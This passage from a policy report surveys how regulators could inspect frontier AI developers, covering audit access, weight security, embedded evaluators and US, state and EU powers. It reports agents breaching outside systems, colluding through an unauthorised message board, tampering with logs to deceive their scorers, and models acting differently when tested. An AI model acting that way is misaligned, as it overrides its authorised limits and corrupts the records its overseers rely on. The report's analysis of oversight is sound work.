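Salvador wants the regulator to have full access to the trained model, and cites Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish four kinds of access:

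| Access | What officials receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to their questions | Run standard tests and try to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Search for harmful answers more efficiently |
| White-box | The weights, the internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune | Study how the model reaches an answer and train it further to reveal hidden abilities |
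| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Trace a fault to its source and design better tests |

Inspectors can't use black-box access to check how much compute a developer used, because no set of answers from the model can show whether training took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 1.4 × 10²⁶. They need outside-the-box access, which includes the training records. White-box access would help them check the model but doesn't include those records, so a law should provide for both white-box and outside-the-box access.

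*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a reasonable case for starting with black-box access as the legal minimum, because it works on any model, gives direct evidence of what the system does and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing the risks of deeper access through what they call de facto white-box access, which lets officials run any test on the model but not copy its weights.

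*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what each level of access adds. In one experiment, an auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or swapped in its response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor who saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Internal information raised the average score by about 0.19. The models were small and built for the experiment, but the result is relevant to an inspector who suspects a company of doctoring its answers.

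The same researchers tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 conversations but no access to the models' internal calculations, the detector scored 0.90 on average. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to more layers added very little. Even with full access, scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from the detectors' training data. A regulator might therefore get most of the benefit of full internal access from limited access, but it shouldn't treat a failure to detect lies as proof that a model is honest.

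### No standard to inspect against

None of these methods can show that a declared run was safe, because there is no accepted list of safety requirements for training runs. *Certified Safe* contrasts this with the FAA's rules for commercial space launches, which limit the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001. Nobody can reliably calculate such a figure for an AI model. Salvador considers the lack of a complete list of requirements perhaps the most serious obstacle to his scheme, and suggests that early rules should set broad principles while regulators gain experience.

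An inspector can enforce a narrow requirement, such as a ban on certain training data or a duty to test every checkpoint. A law that requires only that training be "safe" would give her no basis for finding a violation.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are less reliable if a model can tell when someone is testing it. A 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues concluded that large language models often can. A model might then refuse to help with a cyberattack during an inspection but agree to the same request from a customer. This weakens the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box tests faithfully show how a system will behave in practice.

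Officials could make their tests look more like ordinary work, or study real customer conversations with private details removed. White-box access may also help if the model's internal calculations differ when it detects a test. Training records are also useful because the model's behaviour during an inspection can't change them. The data manifest, for example, could reveal whether a developer had trained the model on copies of the regulator's tests.

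A company can also deliberately build a product to recognise tests. Salvador gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. The company gave regulators false technical explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told the regulators about the devices.

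## Using inspection powers to verify security

Even if a training run matches its declaration in every detail, the model can still be stolen. To verify security, inspectors have to establish who can access the model's weights and whether any of those people could copy them out. They also have to judge whether the developer's buildings and networks would withstand intruders and dishonest staff. Since 2026, they have also had to consider whether the developer's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) stay within the systems they have permission to use.

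There is no accepted list of requirements for a safe training run. For security there is at least a common scale.

### Five levels of defence

The scale comes from RAND (2024), whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal a model, from cracking a password to sending in soldiers. Its authors interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They then defined five security levels according to the attacker that each should stop:

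| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, an access log |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Few central copies, software that makes copying hard, constant test attacks |
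| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices near the weights |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Level 2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

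The limit on outgoing data can work even after an intruder gets in. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes. If they take up 2 terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, copying them out takes about 23 days, and the company has that long to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought it wouldn't work and would interfere with legitimate use.

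The experts RAND consulted agreed on most of what belongs in the first two security levels, but much less on the top two. Some thought level 3 would keep out everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a law could not simply order developers to meet level 3. A regulator would first have to write requirements that an inspector could check. It would also need a provision like the FAA's "equivalent level of safety", so that a developer could comply by achieving the same protection through other means.

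*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level of the scale into detailed requirements. The first draft, written with security staff from AI companies, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and the vetting of employees. It covers research methods as well as model weights, and counts a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider threat, though it doesn't yet contain measures specific to that threat.

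*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the know-how behind a model. It sets out five parallel levels, which depend mainly on dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because someone can give away a training technique in a short conversation, while stealing weights can take weeks.

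### Certifying a data centre before training

Under Salvador's scheme in *Certified Safe*, developers could train a model only in data centres with adequate security. The regulator could assess each site for a particular model, or certify the site in advance to a security level based on the attackers it could withstand. A site certified to level 3 could then be used for any model that needed level 3 or less. Advance certification would suit cloud companies, which could have a site certified once and offer it to several developers.

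Certifying the building isn't enough, so Salvador would set similar requirements for anything else that gives access to the model. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says some weights are still on researchers' own machines and laptops. Stealing a laptop would be much easier than breaking into a level 4 data centre.

The security required depends on the developer's forecast, and if a model turns out better than predicted, Salvador would raise the level partway through training. But a run lasts several months, and RAND expects some of the higher-level measures to take years. Even the level 5 draft, written well ahead of need, aims only to let a company switch to that level within six months of deciding to. The developer would therefore have to pause the run or move it to a more secure site. A regulator could avoid this by requiring one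 level more than the forecast calls for, but that would be expensive for developers whose forecasts were right.

The regulator could not demand level 5 today either. RAND judged it impossible in 2024, and the drafting group's target is 2028 or 2029, so a law that required it for the most capable models would ban them for now. The group's draft would also require each store of weights to stay inside a single facility, which might rule out training one model across several distant data centres.

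### A security inspection

Suppose a developer has certified that its main data centre meets level 3 and that 40 people can access the weights. An inspector asks for the list of accounts with access, taken directly from the access-control system, and finds 47. She compares them with the company's staff records. Forty belong to the people the developer declared, four to employees who have left, and three to AI agents that run overnight tests.

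The four old accounts may be harmless oversights. To find out, the inspector needs the date each person left and the date each account was last used. If an AI law copied section 704 of the drug statute word for word, she might not get the departure dates, because that section excludes personnel data. The exclusion does little harm in a drug factory, but it would severely hamper a security inspection, which is largely about people.

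The list covers only the copies of the model weights the developer knows about. The 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists include taking a forgotten, less secure copy, so the inspector also picks a few old checkpoints and asks where each one went.

Next the inspector turns to the access log, which records 50,000 sessions over three months. Random sampling works less well here than for altered patient records, because a thief needs only one session. If she reads 500 sessions at random, she has a 1 percent chance of seeing the thief's. She would do better to read every session from the seven unexpected accounts and every session that moved an unusual amount of data, then take a small random sample of the rest. She should also compare the log with a second record, such as the network's count of outgoing data, in case somebody has edited the log.

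Interviews can show whether employees follow the written rules. An inspector might ask an engineer, without his manager in the room, to show her how he loads a checkpoint on an ordinary day. If he has a shortcut that avoids the approved software, the interview is probably the only way she will learn of it. An AI law should therefore require employees to answer inspectors' questions.

The inspector compares the systems each AI agent has permission to use with those it can actually reach. She needs to see a barrier that holds whatever the agent tries, because a developer may believe an agent is confined when it has only been instructed to stay in one place.

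The next step is a penetration test, in which specialists attack the company's systems with its permission. For level 3, RAND recommends an elite, well-funded outside team that has access to the designs and code and also tests what a dishonest employee could do. The regulator should choose the team, since a firm that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The team can try to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights, so that a successful theft doesn't expose them.

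If the team gets the file out, it has proved that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret. Ten people working for two weeks put in 20 person-weeks. Thiergart and colleagues define the top level by an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. That is about 50,000 person-weeks a year, or 2,500 times as much. No affordable test can imitate that, so at the highest levels inspectors can confirm that the required measures are in place but can't test them against the attacker they are meant to stop.

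Finally, the inspector repeats the tests that the company failed in the previous inspection, because a note in the company's files that an engineer fixed the problem is only the company's own claim.

### Borrowing from nuclear plants and defence contractors

Much of this would be familiar to an FDA inspector, who already checks summaries against original records and looks for deletions in automatic logs. The FAA offers a model for checks with a measurable result. If hardware is supposed to limit outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, an official can approve a test plan, watch engineers send a one-gigabyte dummy file, and time the transfer. It should take almost 17 minutes, so a ten-second transfer would show that the limit isn't working.

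Neither agency's methods cover an opponent who adapts. The FAA can test an emergency light in severe cold because it knows in advance what the cold will do, whereas an attacker looks for whatever the test plan left out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this by staging mock assaults on power plants, in which a trained team tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor. A penetration test is the closest equivalent for a computer network, and a regulator could also have testers try to walk into the data centre.

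Defence contracting provides written security requirements. RAND's level 3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the federal rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and its level 5 calls for protection equal to that of Top Secret material. The Defense Department also has a certification programme for contractors' cybersecurity. At its highest level, government assessors examine the company every three years, and a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

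The level 5 draft builds on the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms but departs from government practice by having the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit the site. A law based on the draft would need to give that job to someone outside the company. The draft also expresses doubt that a private employer can vet staff well enough at this level without the government's help.

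### What companies' own reports missed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work at OpenAI's offices, which took a total of six days. A summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate compartments had used an unauthorised message board. The agents also tried to tamper with logs while working out how to deceive the software that scored them. An inspector who sampled logs that the agents could edit might therefore have read altered records.

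The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But OpenAI set the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for more in such cases, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted legislation to compel access after serious incidents if companies would not offer the access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash.

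The breach of an Australian government website shows how slow a company's own reporting can be. An OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June, Australian time. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, they emailed the Australian agency at an address for tips from the public. The company took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

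Those two delays have different remedies. A legal deadline for notice would have shortened the second but not the first, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. An inspector might have helped with the first by finding that nobody was reviewing agents' activity promptly. The government was also slow. Its staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government has said that the agent reached no personal information.

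In October the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relayed a Washington Post report. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had exaggerated the intrusion's importance for national security. Anthropic also said that the agents never reached model weights or source code, and that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral contacted the company.

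Both companies have an interest in their own version of events, and outsiders have little evidence for judging either. An inspector could compare Cathedral's record of what its agents did with Anthropic's monitoring logs to find out how much "some of the activity" was. She could also check whether the weights could be reached from the business systems. The route in was software from other suppliers, which a data centre certificate would not have covered.

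### Inspectors as a new way in

A developer's strongest reason to resist inspection is that it gives spies more people to bribe and more files to steal. RAND's list of theft routes includes vendors who hold a company's information and people whose access the organisation approved. An inspector would fit either description. Government offices are also poor at keeping information secure. Hackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to obtain tens of millions of records, taken from security clearance forms, from the federal Office of Personnel Management.

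Salvador replies that the FAA holds aircraft designs worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that thieves don't regularly steal them. This is only mildly reassuring. Some thefts may be undiscovered, since RAND notes that the most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years. Stolen model weights are also easier to use than stolen airliner drawings, because using them requires only some computers, not a factory.

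A rule against inspectors copying the weights removes the worst danger and barely hinders inspection. Inspectors also don't need access to the weights themselves, because they can check who is able to open a file without opening it. Giving them access would work against a goal of some of RAND's experts, who wanted to reduce the number of people with access to somewhere in the low tens. If a developer had reduced it to 30, giving six inspectors the same access would raise the total by a fifth.

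The files that inspectors do need can stay in a reading room on the developer's premises. The regulator then has no copies for a hacker to steal, but it also has none to consult if the developer later denies what a document said. To address this, it could keep a hash of each file and require the developer to preserve the original. People can still remember what they see in a reading room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a glimpse of a screen can give away some methods, so the developer should be able to hide technical details irrelevant to security, provided a second official can check what was hidden.

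Tests can run on the developer's own machines for the same reason. At level 4, RAND would ban outside devices near the weights, so an inspector who brought in her own laptop would break one of the rules she was there to enforce. A dishonest developer could rig its machines. To guard against that, the regulator could supply a computer that its own staff set up and seal, and that never leaves the site.

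Vetting inspectors guards against spies who apply for the job. Salvador also proposes a waiting period before staff who leave the regulator can join a developer. Both measures reduce the number of people willing to do the work, and the FDA struggles to fill such posts even without them.

The inspection report may be the most dangerous document for a thief to steal from the regulator's files, because it lists security weaknesses the company hasn't fixed yet. Trade-secret law doesn't stop hackers, so the detailed findings should stay at the company's site. The regulator's office needs a record only of how serious each weakness is and when the company must fix it.

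Developers already take a security risk when they work with cloud companies, contractors and software suppliers. With these precautions, a few inspectors who never touch the weights add a small risk to that, and they may find the four old accounts before someone else does. Checks on training have a worse balance of risk and benefit, because they can require showing inspectors the developer's most valuable methods.

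### How long a pass lasts

Suppose the developer passes its inspection on 3 March. On 10 March it hires a contractor and gives him access, and on 20 March a team copies a checkpoint to a new site. The inspector's findings are then out of date, because they cover neither the contractor's access nor the new site.

Security can also get worse when the company changes nothing. RAND cites a database showing that attackers had exploited at least 186 of the software flaws discovered in 2022, or about one every two days. A network that withstood a test attack may have a publicly known flaw two days later, and its security then depends on how fast the company installs the fix.

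A security certificate should expire, and changes such as adding a site or giving agents wider permissions should trigger a new check. Between inspections, the regulator could require a continuous record of access that the developer can add to but not alter.

Passing an inspection in March also can't show that the model weights were secure in January. An intruder may have copied them before the company began keeping good logs, and fixing the vulnerability afterwards doesn't recover the stolen copies.

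## Who can look inside AI companies today

No American law written for AI lets officials enter a frontier developer's offices or data centres to check how it trains or protects its models. As of December 2026, the outsiders who see the most do so at a company's invitation. American officials can demand some records, usually after something has gone wrong, and European officials can also demand access to a model.

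### METR's staff at Anthropic

The closest thing to a resident inspector is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, staff-like access to an AI company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026. He wanted them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun the work.

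Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look 'Under the Hood'* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) reported that Anthropic gave up any veto but can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

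METR published its first large report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), under looser terms. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

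METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

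Outsiders can't check that estimate against the redacted evidence. The public can't see most of what the FDA reads in a drug application either, but the FDA can refuse approval based on what it reads, while METR can only publish its findings.

Even so, the access revealed a closer call than Anthropic's public documents conveyed. In August, the company's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That statement was defensible, but the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic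 risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The blogger SE Gyges rejects the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

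The complaint about numbers is the weakest of these. METR's team of six is three times the technical staff the FAA assigned to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, although the six have a whole company to cover. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the worry about independence. The point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators station in the largest banks, but those examiners get their powers from Congress. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, they can examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. No statute gives METR a right to stay if Anthropic asks it to leave.

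Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Their access is narrower and they have less freedom to publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

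The agreed scope makes this access different from an FDA inspection. An FDA inspector who finds one deleted test result can search other batches for deletions, but an assessor who finds signs of an undeclared training run while studying a model's reasoning may need OpenAI's permission to pursue them. A delay could also matter a great deal if it lasted until after the company released the model.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. The companies were using these models but had not necessarily released them, so a law based only on approval for sale could miss them. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies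 withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions in November were therefore not typical of all METR's work, and they came when METR was asking about research speed, a subject of interest to competitors.

### Testing by the Commerce Department

The federal government's testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It also has a role in the administration's framework for pre-release testing. Its testers rely on what companies agree to supply, and no law penalises a company for declining.

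CAISI is free to publish its results but has stopped doing so. Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent head since a director left after a few months, and his predecessor had lasted only days.

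Two former officials, who asked for anonymity, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gave this some support, relaying a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

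Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither report gives an example of anyone changing a result, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect such a change while CAISSI publishes nothing.

### What the White House has asked for

Pre-release testing under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary for developers. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but generally needs a power granted by Congress to compel a private company. President Biden's 2023 order compelled reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which then let the president require records and inspect premises where necessary to administer the Act. A later president could try to use the same law if Congress keeps it in force, though companies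 would probably argue that a statute about defence supplies doesn't cover routine safety inspections.

Export controls, which the government applied to Anthropic's Fable in 2026, have a firmer legal basis. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, and to foreign nationals inside the United States. It can also demand and inspect the records of people subject to the controls, and violations can be crimes. These information-access powers are tied to the export. An official could ask which foreign customers had used a controlled model and under what licence, but would have little basis for asking whether the developer had tested every checkpoint.

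The administration's newest measure is an accord that Trump signed in late September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Trump has called it "morally binding".

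A task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, oversees the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system that companies would use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate late notification.

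On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

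The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The deadline applies only to hiring auditors, and Stan points out that no date is set for them to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December that lets the auditor read its written policies and little else. The companies that have already let in embedded evaluators may find this commitment easy to keep. It could change more at Nvidia or SpaceX, but how much depends on the contracts they negotiate with the auditors they are paying. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

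### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, which none of the voluntary arrangements can do. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

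In consumer protection cases, the FTC's main form of subpoena is the civil investigative demand. It can require a company to produce documents and physical objects, answer written questions and send people to testify under oath. The demand could cover training logs, security reports and engineers' messages if they are relevant to the investigation. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The agency must generally keep what it collects confidential, but can use it in a case against the company.

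FTC investigators look for unfair or deceptive practices, so a company's promises matter a great deal. Suppose a developer announces in March that it tests every checkpoint for dangerous abilities. In June it deletes most of the checkpoints to save storage, and in October the FTC demands proof. Investigators can read the test results and ask engineers under oath whether they skipped any tests, but they can't run a missing test on a deleted checkpoint. An official making a routine visit in April could have picked a checkpoint and asked to see the test repeated.

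A routine inspector doesn't need to suspect a problem before visiting. The FTC usually opens a case after a complaint, a news story or an incident raises suspicion, and by then the model may have been in use for months. It can act earlier under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they assessed the safety of chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. Companies answer such orders with their own written accounts, and no inspector visits to check them.

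An investigation can lead to continuing checks. When Google settled FTC charges over its Buzz social network in 2011, it agreed to independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require security audits, but it would bind only that company and only after the FTC had built a case.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold Salvador proposed. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must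 tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement partly covers models that a company never sells, and it has no close parallel in FDA product approval or FAA certification. But the company writes the summaries itself. It can also redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, although it must explain the nature of the redactions where it can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

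*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The law's provisions for verification are limited. It does not require outside audits or give officials a right to enter a developer's premises. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General can also subpoena records under the state's general investigative powers, but only as part of an investigation, as with the FTC. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. This may prove the most useful part of the law for verification, because a whistleblower can tell officials where to look, as one did in the Ranbaxy case.

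Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (November 2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours of noticing them, about a fifth of California's usual limit. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

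Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. No other state requires this. Unlike a published framework, an audit lets an outsider check a company's public claims against its records, but it isn't an inspection by the state. How well the audits work will depend largely on whether developers hire their own auditors, an arrangement that has worked poorly in other industries, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's study.

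### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission broader legal powers over frontier models than any of the other governments now has. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, and they apply to any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, wherever it is based.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the technical documents the Act makes it keep, and any other information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. If a developer's cluster had 15 days of unexplained computing, the Commission could request the scheduler's logs under this article, provided it could connect them to one of the Act's requirements. The developer's own staff would still find and send the files, as a company's staff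 do when the FDA demands records remotely.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself when the documents are not enough to settle whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating risks on a European scale from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt a test of the second kind. The Act presumes that a model is in the most capable group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

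Source code would show an evaluator how the training program works, but not necessarily which data the developer used or what weights the program produced. The article doesn't mention weights, though the Commission could argue that "technical means" covers them. A developer worried about theft would probably resist sending them. Letting evaluators run tests on the developer's own machines, as Casper and colleagues suggest, might satisfy both the Commission and the developer.

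A company that refuses either kind of request, or answers with misleading information, faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, about 22 times the total of a year of the FAA's maximum daily fines. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The Commission must protect the trade secrets and source code it receives.

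The EU AI Act leaves two large gaps in the Commission's powers. First, Articles 91 and 92 give officials no right to enter a building, although the Digital Services Act of 2022 already lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. Article 75 of the AI Act does give the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Under general EU product law, these powers can include site visits, but they are aimed at the finished product, such as a chatbot, and would be hard to use in a data centre in Texas. Second, the Act generally excludes research and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. A developer that trained a powerful model and kept it for internal use could therefore argue that the Commission had no power to ask about it.

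The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short for settled practice to have formed on how long a developer gets to answer a request or how deep an evaluation may go.

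### The powers side by side

The table compares the main forms of access with the powers of the FDA and FAA. "Systems" means direct access to a company's computers or models, not copies of its records.

| Who looks | Entry | Records | Systems | Testing | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, at drug plants and study sites | Yes, at reasonable times | Most production and study records, with some data excluded | Yes, at study sites | Can take and test samples | It commits a crime, and a plant's drugs count as adulterated |
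| FAA, at applicants and certificate holders | Yes, where needed to judge compliance | The applicant must submit proof that its design complies | Inspectors check software versions | Can make any test needed to judge compliance | It can be denied a certificate or lose one |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, by invitation | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | Internal tools | By agreement | No legal penalty |
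| OpenAI's assessors | By agreement | Within an agreed scope | Within an agreed scope | Within an agreed scope | No legal penalty |
| CAISSI | No right | What the company shares | Models that the company supplies | Yes, by agreement | No legal penalty |
| Auditors under the White House accord | As the contract allows | As the contract allows | As the contract allows | As the contract allows | No legal penalty |
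| Commerce Department, under export controls | No routine safety inspections | Records on controlled technology | No general access | No | Civil or criminal penalties |
| FTC | No routine visits | Anything relevant to an investigation | No direct access | Can't require a test | A court can order it to comply |
| California and New York | No routine visits | Published frameworks and incident reports | No | No | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation |
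| Illinois | No routine visits by officials | Independent audits from 2028 | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | It breaks state law |
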